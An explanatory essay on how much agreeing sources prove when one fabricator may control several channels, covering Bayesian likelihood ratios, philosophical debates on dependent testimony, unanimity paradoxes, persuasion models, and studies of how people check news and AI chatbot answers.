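# Corroboration when one fabricator controls several channels

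## What does a second source add to the first?

Corroboration is the support that a second source gives to a first source's report by agreeing with it. People rely on it to guard against error and lies. Courts look for a second witness, and someone who receives a surprising message may call a friend to ask whether it is true. How much the second source adds depends on how it is connected to the first, and philosophers and probability theorists have worked out how in some detail.

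A clerk at a small firm receives an email in the name of a regular supplier, giving new bank details and asking for this month's invoice to be paid into the new account. An hour later, a text message apparently from the supplier's manager gives the same account number. Then a caller who says she is the supplier's bookkeeper confirms the change. The clerk now has three reports that agree. They may come from three people at the supplier or from one thief with a stolen email password and two phones, and the clerk may be unable to tell which.

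A *channel* is any route by which information reaches a person, such as the email, the text and the call in this case, or an informant, a letter from a bank, a search engine or the person's own eyes in others. A *fabricator* is a party that deliberately produces false evidence and presents it as genuine. A *controlled channel* is one whose content the fabricator can write, alter, withhold or answer for, as the thief answers for the phone number in the text message. Two sources are *independent* if, given the truth of the matter, the errors or lies of one are unrelated to those of the other.

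### The arithmetic of agreement

The weight of a single piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A positive result is three times as probable from a sick patient, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Evidence with a ratio of 1, however impressive it looks, gives no reason to change one's confidence in the claim, because it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

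Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how new evidence should change a probability, is easiest to use with odds. Odds set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

To get back to a probability, divide the first number in the odds by the sum of the two.

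Three fairly weak reports can make an unlikely claim likely if they are independent. Suppose the clerk knows that suppliers seldom change banks and starts by giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that this one has. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. After the email, the odds are 4 to 9, which is 4 out of 13, or 31%. If the text message is independent of the email, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9, or 64%. An independent phone call raises them to 64 to 9, or 88%.

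Counting cases gives the same result and shows more clearly where the gain comes from. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suppliers have changed banks, and such an email turns up for 80% of those that have and 20% of those that have not. (Real fraud is rarer than that, but these rates give the ratio of 4.) The email then appears in 80 genuine cases and 180 false ones, and 80 out of 260 is 31%. An independent text message with the same rates appears in 64 of the 80 genuine cases but only 36 of the 180 false ones, so it is useful because it is absent from most of the false cases.

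If one person sends both messages, so that a text follows every email, the text appears in all 80 genuine cases and all 180 false ones. It rules out no false cases, so the share of genuine cases stays at 31%. A third or tenth message from the same person would not change that.

| Agreeing sources | Odds if independent | Probability if independent | Probability if all repeat one original |
|---|---|---|---|
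| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 31% |

The definition of independence has to hold the truth fixed because good sources often agree anyway. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines two students who each get five out of six logic questions right. They will give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time without looking at each other's papers, because both are usually right. So frequent agreement is no sign of a link. The test is whether the arrival of the email makes the text message more probable, supposing the supplier has *not* changed banks. It does if one thief is behind the messages, but it would not if they came from three honest strangers.

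### Newspapers, witnesses and gurus

The best-known example of worthless agreement comes from section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he imagines someone who buys "several copies of the morning paper" to assure himself that its contents are true. Wittgenstein used the image for a narrower point about a person who checks a remembered train time by calling to mind a page of the timetable. He objects that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* argues that readers often mistake the passage for a point about the reliability of memory, when Wittgenstein was asking whether there had ever been anything definite to remember. The newspaper example still fits the clerk's problem well, because comparing two sources can expose only errors that entered after the sources diverged.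 A second copy of the paper would expose a smudged digit in the first, but not a reporter's mistake, which went into both.

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described the opposite case, in which several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the passage. Each witness alone proves little, but together they make the story highly probable, because false witnesses could have told any of a vast number of stories and would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Lewis compared this coincidence to drawing marbles from a very large lot and getting the one white marble every time.

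William Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten suspects, in which each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Suppose that every suspect starts at 10% and that a liar picks one of the innocent names at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him half the time. If he is innocent, a witness names him one time in eighteen, because the witness has to be a liar and has to pick Smith out of nine names. That is a likelihood ratio of 9, so one witness who names Smith raises his probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second independent one raises it to 90%. The reports have this force because liars who choose independently usually name different people. If the two witnesses are either both honest or both lying, and the liars agree on a name beforehand, the second adds nothing to the first. Similarly, the clerk's three matching account numbers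 make three separate mistakes very hard to believe, but they are just what a single author would produce.

*Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) sets out two conditions in Lewis's argument. The reports must be independent, and each must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour later denied the second condition, holding that enough independent agreement could establish a story even if each report alone were worthless. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved that Lewis was right on the standard probabilistic reading. In the odds form, a worthless report has a ratio of 1, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. Poston answers that a different formal model, which scores how well hypotheses explain the reports, does favour truth-telling once several witnesses agree. That dispute is unresolved, but both Lewis and BonJour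 required the witnesses to be independent.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, brought the point to bear on a layperson who must choose between rival experts and is tempted to count heads. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their number may be large, but their agreement is no further reason to accept the guru's view, and the same goes for people who uncritically pass on a rumour. Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio of two agreeing sources into two factors. Write *H* for the claim, *X* for the first source's assertion of it and *Y* for the second's:

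$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The left-hand factor is the weight of the first source alone, and the right-hand factor is what the second one adds. A blind follower always agrees, whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand factor is 1 divided by 1, and the second source adds nothing. A follower who agrees 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the rate is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

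A second source adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways a source can meet this condition. It may not rely on the first at all, like another eyewitness, or it may start from the first source's report and examine it critically, with a real chance of rejecting it. He concludes that a small group of reliable, independent sources can outweigh a larger group that lacks these qualities.

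### When a dependent source still helps

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey objected to the general principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, and she rejected Goldman's and other accounts of dependence. Barnett illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Chad takes his answer from Beth. Lackey distinguishes people who rely on a source autonomously, assessing its reliability and watching for reasons to doubt it, from people who merely parrot it. If Chad checks Beth's answer before he copies it, his agreement is worth something. It may be worth something even if he only checked beforehand that Beth is good at logic, because an outsider then learns that someone has vetted her.

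These examples are convincing, but they do less damage to Goldman than they may seem to. His right-hand factor already gives credit to a follower who would sometimes have refused to follow. Barnett would keep the principle and define dependence by prediction: one opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew how the two people worked, and knew the first opinion, could have foretold the second with certainty. A Chad who might have caught a mistake is not completely dependent in this sense. Much of the quarrel, then, is over how to use the word. (Not all of it: David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and finds fault with the formal argument itself.)

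Barnett supposes that Chad finds and corrects half of Beth's mistakes. Suppose a colleague in the clerk's case similarly looks into the emailed request before endorsing it, never rejecting a genuine request and catching half of the false ones. Her agreement is certain if the claim is true and has a probability of one half if it is false, a ratio of 2. The odds go from 4 to 9 to 8 to 9, and the probability rises from 31% to 47%. That is more than a blind copy gives and less than the 64% from an independent source. A colleague who catches nine false requests in ten would add a ratio of 10 and raise the probability to 82%, well above the figure for the independent source, even though she starts from the first report. This supports Lackey's further claim that the weight an opinion deserves does not simply rise with its independence.

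### Copying, shared error and control

Sources can fail to be independent for quite different reasons, and the reason matters to anyone trying to find the link.

Innocent copying is the most familiar way for one source to depend on another. A website reprints a news agency's story, or a colleague forwards a supplier's email to a clerk without reading it closely. The copier will usually tell anyone who asks where the information came from. Tracing the copies to their original doesn't reduce the original's weight as evidence.

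Sources can share an error without ever having been in contact. Barnett's example is a crowd of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that, by stipulation, nobody can misapply. If a million of them say that a certain chicken is male, an onlooker should be 90% confident, just as if only one had said so, even though the million may never have met and may each have discovered the method alone. In the clerk's office, two colleagues might separately compare the email's logo and signature with those on older emails and decide it is genuine. A good forgery would fool both. Asking where they heard it would reveal no connection, because they are linked by how they checked, and a third colleague who used the same method wouldn't help.

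When one party deliberately controls both sources, the calculation is the same as for blind copying. If the thief sends a text after every email, the text adds a likelihood ratio of 1. But the thief has a reason to hide the link, and can do so by varying the writing style, spacing out the messages and adding small discrepancies. These differences can make the messages look independent when they aren't. Barnett shows this with the example of Chad, who rolls a die before each answer, contradicts Beth on a six and otherwise copies her. Nobody could predict his answers with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but his answer is no further evidence to someone who already knows Beth's, since it can only add information about the die.

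Unlike a reprinted story or a bad method, a fabricator can also respond to doubt. If the clerk hesitates, the thief can send another confirmation, or answer when the clerk calls the number at the bottom of the email. Copying a story doesn't reduce the original's value as evidence, but here the first email is unreliable too, because the thief sent it to pass off a false claim. So even a modest chance that one party controls every channel limits what agreement among them can prove, however many there are.

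## What does agreement prove if one party may control every source?

The clerk can at best estimate the probability that one thief is responsible for all the messages, and can then use that estimate directly in the likelihood ratio.

### The control formula

Suppose that *n* sources all affirm a claim. Let *c* be the probability that one party controls all of them and makes them all affirm the claim, whether or not it is true. Otherwise the sources are independent, and each affirms the claim with probability *t* if it is true and *f* if it is false.

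If the claim is true, unanimous agreement can arise in two ways. With probability *c*, the controlling party produces it. With probability 1 − *c* nobody controls the sources, and all *n* of them then affirm the claim with probability *t*ⁿ. The same reasoning applies to a false claim, with *f* in place of *t*. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio of unanimous agreement:

$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,t^{n}}{c + (1-c)\,f^{n}}$$

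If *c* is 0, the ratio is (*t*/*f*)ⁿ, because each independent source multiplies it by *t*/*f*. If *c* is 1, the ratio is 1 and the agreement provides no evidence either way.

With the clerk's earlier figures, *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2. The table shows what happens if there is also a 1% chance that one party controls every source.

| Agreeing sources | Ratio if known to be independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of control | Clerk's probability, starting from 10% |
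|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 30% |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 59% |
| 3 | 64 | 29 | 76% |
| 4 | 256 | 36 | 80% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 78% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 12 | 56% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 2 | 19% |

The ratio peaks at four sources and then falls. Suppose there are 10,000 true claims and 10,000 false ones, and one party controls the sources in 100 cases of each. When the clerk has two sources, both confirm 396 of the other 9,900 false claims by honest mistake. Such mistakes are still the main danger, and a third source would remove most of them. With four sources, honest mistakes account for only 16 of the false claims that pass, while control accounts for 100. A fifth source would remove 13 of the 16 but none of the 100.

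Requiring agreement from more sources also excludes more true claims, because an honest source fails to confirm one true claim in five. Of the 9,900 true claims whose sources no one party controls, 4,055 get four confirmations out of four, 1,063 get ten out of ten and only 114 get twenty out of twenty. Adding the 100 true and 100 false claims whose sources are controlled gives 214 true claims and 100 false ones at twenty sources, a ratio of about 2, as shown in the table.

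The ratio is also capped at 1/*c*, where *c* is the chance of control, because the top of the formula can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't go below *c*. At a 1% chance of control, the cap is 100, however many sources agree and however reliable they are. The ratio peaks at about 5 with three sources if the chance is 10%, and at about 1,860 with seven sources if it is one in 10,000. So after the first few confirmations, the clerk gains more from finding out whether one party could be behind them than from collecting another.

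The ratio's ceiling holds in every version of the model, but its fall depends on honest sources being fallible. If they always confirmed a true claim, *t* would be 1 and the ratio would climb towards 1/*c* without falling. The fall also depends on counting every source the clerk asked, including any that stayed silent or disagreed. For a true claim, honest sources would often give thirty confirmations out of thirty-seven, but hardly ever thirty out of thirty.

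### When only a false claim attracts control

The formula so far assumes that the controlling party would affirm the claim whether or not it was true. That fits an advertiser, who will praise a product good or bad. It doesn't fit the thief, who has nothing to gain from confirming a genuine change of bank. If control occurs only when the claim is false, *c* becomes the share of false claims that have a fabricator behind every source, and it drops out of the top of the formula:

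$$\frac{t^{n}}{c + (1-c)\,f^{n}}$$

For a handful of sources this makes little difference. The ratio for four confirmations falls from 36 to 35. But with twenty-one sources the ratio drops below 1, where before it levelled off at 1, and from there on each further confirmation makes the claim less likely. Thirty honest sources would all confirm a true claim only about once in 800 times, while a fabricator produces thirty confirmations for one false claim in 100. The ratio is then 0.12, so unanimity is about eight times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. A clerk who initially gave the claim a 10% probability should lower it to 1.4%.

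A single denial rules out control by a fabricator who always makes every source agree. Nine confirmations and one denial therefore have the same ratio as they would from independent sources, 4⁸ or 65,536, while ten confirmations out of ten have a ratio of only 11. This gives a fabricator a reason to make some reports differ, as the British did with their double agents. If the fabricator stages exactly one denial in half of all controlled cases, the ratio for nine confirmations out of ten falls to about 54.

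### Unanimous witnesses

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed the same kind of fall for systems that may have a hidden fault. Its simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during manufacture, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. After five straight positive tests, confidence in a British origin starts to fall and eventually returns to 50%, because a pot with a long run of positives probably came from one of those workshops.

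Gunn and colleagues then applied the model to identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people. They took their error rates from an experiment published in 1994. Witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time, and when the culprit was absent, 80% of them picked someone anyway. In a line of six, an innocent suspect would therefore have a 13.3% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues added a small chance that the whole parade is biased, for example because only the suspect matches the description. In a biased parade, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

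If 1% of identity parades are biased and the suspect starts with an even chance of being guilty, the calculated confidence in guilt peaks at 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 59% with ten. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten are still weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues also considered a fault that is related to the truth. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% instead of 50%. The thief is an extreme case, since control occurs only when the claim is false, so confidence falls towards zero. If the test still worked a little on contaminated pots, confidence would dip and then climb back towards certainty as weak evidence built up. So a long run of agreement can still prove something if the truth has enough influence on what the controlled sources report.

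Unanimous agreement is not suspicious when honest sources are very unlikely to be wrong. Derek Abbott, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in a University of Adelaide press release, *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016). If a suspect had held all the witnesses hostage for a month, everyone would expect them to agree on who the kidnapper was. In the formula, *t* is close to 1 in such cases.

The paper presents an ancient Jewish rule as an early recognition of the problem. According to the Talmud, if the 23 judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime, he was acquitted. Gunn and colleagues calculate that 23 unanimous witnesses in their parade model would leave the probability of guilt barely above chance. Their interpretation of the rule is less certain than this calculation. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog objected that the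 passage is generally taken to mean that a court should stay open to new evidence, and that it doesn't treat a unanimous verdict as wrong.

In a blog post also titled *Too good to be true*, Gelman responded to a news report that witnesses become less likely to be right as more of them agree, until they do no better than a random guess. He thought the claim made no sense and suspected that it depended heavily on an assumption of independence. He also found no data from actual police line-ups in the paper. He granted that the mathematics was interesting and had some relevance to real problems, but saw no reason to trust its results for line-ups.

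He is right about the particular numbers. The witnesses' error rates come from an experiment, but the 1% rate of biased parades and the 90% rate of picking the suspect in them are assumptions, and the position of the peak depends on both. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real parades would have many degrees of bias, and that the result would depend heavily on how common each degree was, which they had too little data to model. They suspect that failure rates below 1% are too optimistic, and higher rates would make the peak come sooner. Commenters on Gelman's post added that witnesses could all pick the same person because of one striking feature, such as blond hair, without any misconduct. Unanimity therefore doesn't prove misconduct, but witnesses who shared such an error would still provide less evidence than their number suggests.

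Repetition has the same limit when no witnesses are involved. The paper's last example is a computer checking whether a number supplied by a possible attacker is prime. Each round of a standard test passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to one in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate from data on faulty memory that the chance of this happening in a month is 2.6 in ten trillion. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk, and running the test again on the same machine doesn't reduce it.

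### Persuading someone who sees no link

The formula describes someone who allows for the possibility that one party controls the sources. People don't always do this. Experiments have found that they show *correlation neglect*, which means treating linked sources as if they were independent. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studies a sender who designs many signals for a receiver who makes this mistake. It proves that the sender can lead the receiver to almost any belief she chooses, including a different one for each possible state of the world, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of signals grows.

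The receiver in the model is competent with any single signal. He knows how reliable each one is and draws the right conclusion from it. His mistake is in combining them. Write *p*(ω) for his starting probability that the world is in state ω, and μᵢ(ω) for the probability that signal *i* would justify if it came alone. After *m* signals his belief is

$$\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i(\omega)\,/\,p(\omega)^{m-1}}{\sum_{\upsilon}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i(\upsilon)\,/\,p(\upsilon)^{m-1}\right)}$$

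where the sum runs over every possible state υ. The division by *p*(ω)ᵐ⁻¹ is there because each μᵢ already includes the starting probability, which should count only once. This would be the correct rule if the signals really were independent.

Suppose a claim starts with an even chance of being true, and ten signals arrive that would each justify a belief of 60% on their own. One signal moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. A receiver who treats the signals as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each signal and gets nearly 58 to 1, or 98%. If the ten signals are copies of one another, the correct answer is still 60%.

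A sender who wants the receiver to hold the same belief whatever the truth, as the thief does, needs only copies. Levy and colleagues give a formula for a sender who wants a receiver to act and a receiver who acts once the claim seems at least as likely as not. The clerk starts at 10%, so by this formula a single signal that always affirms a true claim can also affirm one false claim in nine and still bring the clerk to 50%. If the sender sends the signal twice, it can affirm a third of false claims, and with ten copies it can affirm 80% of them. Someone who knew about the copying would give the claim only a 12% chance after seeing all ten.

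Making the receiver believe the opposite of the truth in every case is harder. Levy and colleagues imagine an "evil" sender with this goal. Two states are equally likely at the start, and she succeeds if the receiver assigns a probability of at least two-thirds to the wrong one. Every signal must be as accurate as the receiver thinks it is. She can fool him a third of the time with one signal and 41% of the time with two identical signals. No number of identical signals can raise this above half, because any signal that points to a state must appear more often when that state is true.

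The fabricator does better if her signals sometimes disagree. Suppose she has ten, each right 60% of the time. In a third of cases, she makes all ten correct. In the rest, she makes four correct and six wrong. Each signal is still right 60% of the time overall, because it is right every time in the first group of cases and 40% of the time in the second. A receiver who thinks the signals are independent will take a six-to-four split as odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, in favour of the wrong answer, so she fools him two-thirds of the time.

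With more signals, she can make each one weaker and tell the truth in fewer cases. If she has 10,000 signals that are each right 51% of the time, the same method fools the receiver in about 98% of cases, using splits of 5,009 to 4,991. Each signal is still at least as reliable as advertised. Because the split is nearly even, it doesn't look too good to be true, and a rule that treated only unanimity as suspicious would miss the deception.

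The result relies on strong assumptions, and Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. The sender fixes her whole plan before she knows the truth and can't change it afterward. She may use as many signals as she likes, and the receiver never suspects that they are connected. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that such a receiver is an ordinary Bayesian when only one signal arrives, and that the order of the signals doesn't affect him. So the theorem doesn't cover someone who begins to wonder, halfway through, why so many messages are coming. However, it understates what a fabricator can do in one respect. A thief writing from a supplier's real email account makes a signal less reliable than the receiver believes, which the model's sender can't do.

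### What suspicion can recover

A receiver who knew exactly how the sender had linked the signals would be hard to fool. If he knew that all ten were copies, he would count one and ignore the rest. If he knew the evil sender's plan, he would always find the truth, because under that plan unanimous signals are right, and when the signals split, the minority is right. But a fabricator doesn't reveal the plan, and a receiver who only suspects a link has much less information.

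One approach is to allow for a limited amount of correlation. Levy and Razin (2020), in *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures*, considered someone who understands each source alone but is unsure how the sources are linked. This person accepts that the whole set of signals may be up to *a* times as probable as it would be if the sources were independent, or as little as 1/*a* times. Levy and Razin proved that this person's odds can then differ from those of someone who assumes independence by a factor of at most *a*².

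That protects against a few signals but not against many. Suppose *a* is 10, so the naive odds may be wrong by a factor of 100. Ten signals of 60% give naive odds of 58 to 1, which the most cautious reading cuts to about 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 37%. Twenty such signals give naive odds of about 3,300 to 1, and even the most cautious reading is then 97%. Levy and Razin point out that someone who allows for correlation only up to a fixed limit can end up acting just like someone who has never thought of it. They suggest that this happened before the 2008 financial crisis to analysts rating securities built from large numbers of mortgages.

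Allowing for the possibility that one party controls every source works better because it doesn't limit how strongly the reports can be linked. A 1% chance of such control makes ten false confirmations nearly 100,000 times as probable as ten independent mistakes would be, and that factor grows with each further confirmation. The same 1% chance keeps the likelihood ratio below 100, however many sources agree. A receiver who prefers a limit like Levy and Razin's would have to raise it as more agreeing reports came in.

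In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) ask which strategy does best in the worst case when a receiver knows how reliable each source is alone but nothing about how the sources are linked. They proved that, for a choice between two actions with two possible states of the world, this strategy is to use the best single source and ignore all the others.

In their example, a treatment helps a patient with Covid by 30 points and harms a patient with flu by 20. Half of the patients have Covid and half have flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, while a fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Treating everyone with a cough yields an average of 8.5 points, and treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5. No rule that combines the two symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5, because each such rule does no better than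 that under some possible link between the symptoms.

When there are more than two possible actions, it can be worth using several sources. De Oliveira and colleagues show that, with two possible states, one of the safest strategies always follows a unanimous recommendation but never takes a more extreme action than the sources would recommend individually. If the clerk could also make a small test payment, and each message alone justified only that, ten agreeing messages would still justify only a test payment. Someone who believed the messages were independent would send the full amount.

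If the sources really are independent, a receiver this cautious gives up most of the information they could have given him. The guarantee also requires him to know how reliable each source is on its own. The clerk can't be sure of that for an email account that a thief may have taken over, because the account's good record dates from when only the supplier was writing from it.

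## How often do people check a claim, and does checking help?

The clerk received three reports without asking for any, but more often a person has one report and must look for a second. Most people say they do this, at least with news. Records of their browsing suggest they seldom do, although the records cover only some ways of checking. In several experiments, people who looked for a second source became more likely to believe a false story.

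### Surveys and browsing records

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* reports a December 2025 survey of 3,560 US adults. In it, 82% said they at least sometimes "do their own research" to check the accuracy of news stories, and 37% said they do so extremely or very often. These figures probably overstate how often people corroborate news. Of the respondents, 94% called such research at least somewhat important, which gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they do. The phrase is also loose. Most respondents (84%) associated it with comparing information from different sources, but 70% associated it with questioning what major news organisations report, which a person can do without consulting anything else.

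Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent. In March 2025 they made about 69,000 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI-written summary above the usual results. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

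The summaries may not account for the whole difference between 8% and 15%. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Questions often have short answers, so people who asked them might have clicked less even without a summary.

A click is also an imperfect measure of checking. Someone who looks up a shop's opening hours usually has nothing to verify. Someone who does want to verify a claim might compare the extracts on the results page, search again in different words or phone a friend, and none of these would count as a click. People also click because they want more detail. So the 1% isn't the share of AI summaries that people check. It does show how rarely they open a cited page, which is the surest way to find out whether the page supports the summary. (The true figure may be slightly higher, because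 the researchers recorded only the first three sources in each summary and collected the results pages in April, after the searches.)

Among people who use AI chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original news source, according to the executive summary of the Reuters Institute's 2026 report. The Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports 4% because it counts all respondents in 27 countries and territories, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news. The figures agree, since 42% of 9% is just under 4%.

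| Route to the news | Always or often click through: all respondents | Always or often click through: people who use that route for news |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

People who get news from chatbots report clicking through about as often as people who get it from search engines. But the chatbot users are unusually keen followers of the news, so later users may not share their habits. Their answers also vary widely by country, from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

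The 42% can't be compared directly with the 1% in the browsing data, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of visits. The survey also asked about standalone chatbots, not summaries on a search page. The Reuters Institute warns, too, that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds best. It also found that a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. If the chatbot also supplied the story, someone who does this has consulted the same channel twice.

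### Checking an AI system's answer

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked those familiar with generative AI to describe in their own words whether they checked its results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did.

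Only 25% mentioned comparing the results with another source, such as a website or a search engine. Others may have done so without mentioning it, since the question was open-ended. But many described other checks, such as reading the answer for relevance or tone. Those checks can catch a clumsy answer but not a well-written false statement.

About one in nine said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the only errors are hard to spot. It would do little against a fabricator, who tries not to look suspicious. Others saw no need to check. One trusted the AI "because it has access to the entire internet", and some said checking would use up the time they had hoped to save.

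Two studies have recorded what people do with the sources that chatbots cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) gave 12 undergraduates questions to put to nine chatbots and asked them to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but they clicked on only about 12% of them and held the cursor over about 22%. They were still satisfied with most of the answers.

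Twelve students are too few for a reliable percentage, and they may have known some of the answers already (one question was why leaves change colour in the fall). Still, they clicked on few sources even though their task was to judge accuracy. Making sources easier to see doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four ways of displaying sources in an experiment with 394 people. People hovered over the sources much more with the more visible designs, but they rarely clicked on them with any of the four.

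### Where people turn when they suspect a falsehood

People may check more carefully when a story matters and they already doubt it. Asked where they would check such a story, respondents to the 2025 survey in the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* most often named a news source they trust, an official source such as a government website, or a search engine. Most named at least two places.

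A trusted news source was the most popular place to check a claim, chosen by 38% of respondents. The share who would rely on publishers rises to 43% if it includes people who would look for traditional news outlets through a search engine or on social media. People aged 18 to 34 were much more likely than older people to say they would use social media, other users' comments or AI chatbots. Overall, 13% didn't know where they would go, but among the fifth of the sample who couldn't say where they stood politically, the figure was 29%.

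These answers show where people would begin a check. Choosing a trusted newspaper or a government website also means choosing which source to believe, but choosing a search engine doesn't, because the pages it returns depend on the words people type.

### Searching for a false story

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested whether searching online helps people recognise false news. Each day they sent members of the public the most popular recent articles from several groups of mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the study classified each one as either "true" or "false or misleading" based on their most common verdict.

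In the first experiment, a randomly chosen group was encouraged to search online before judging the articles. That group was 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, an increase of about a fifth, from roughly 30% to 36%. Four further experiments, which varied the timing, topic and method, also found an increase.

| Experiment | Comparison | When people judged the article | Rise in share rating a false article true |
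|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People encouraged to search and people not encouraged | Within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | Within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The same people before and after searching | 3 to 6 months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | The same people before and after searching, Covid-19 stories only | Within 72 hours | 6.7 points |
| 5 | People required to search on Google and people not required to | Within 72 hours | 10.7 points |

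The second experiment shows that searching could undo a correct judgement. After searching, 17.6% of people who had first rated a false article as false or misleading changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had first believed the article changed their answer to false or misleading. The third experiment used the same articles months later, when fact-checkers had had time to publish corrections, and the effect was almost as large.

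In the second, third and fourth experiments, a second look at the article might have changed some minds without any search. The first and fifth avoid this weakness because they randomly assigned people to search, and their results were in the same direction.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the fifth experiment, belief rose by 15 points for true articles and 10.7 for false ones. In the second, it rose by 2 points for true articles and 7 for false ones. For many of these people, the search results seem to have supported true and false articles alike, so finding support for an article was weak evidence that it was true.

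### Data voids

In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded the first ten Google results for each search. Aslett and colleagues then looked up the news sites in NewsGuard, a service whose journalists rate sites for reliability. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results were at least one-tenth unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites.

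The poor results may not have caused the false beliefs, because people chose their own search words, and those who chose badly may have been easier to convince anyway. But the pattern fits the idea of a *data void*, which Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd proposed in 2019 as an explanation. A data void is a subject or search term about which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns mostly unreliable pages. Most false stories are never fact-checked, and when a fact-check does appear, it may come days or weeks later. Meanwhile, low-quality sites copy the story from one another, so a reader who searches for it finds several that agree.

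The wording of a search can lead someone to unreliable sites. About 9% of searches in the fifth experiment consisted of the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Sometimes that site was the original article, which can't corroborate itself. With the original article excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%.

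One false article in the experiment warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among people who looked into it, 63% of searches for "famine" that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that left it out. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so it led mainly to sites telling the same story.

A fabricator can therefore make search results support a lie without controlling the search engine, by putting an unusual phrase in the false story and publishing a few other pages that use it. Readers who check the story will search for that phrase, and the results will look like something they found independently.

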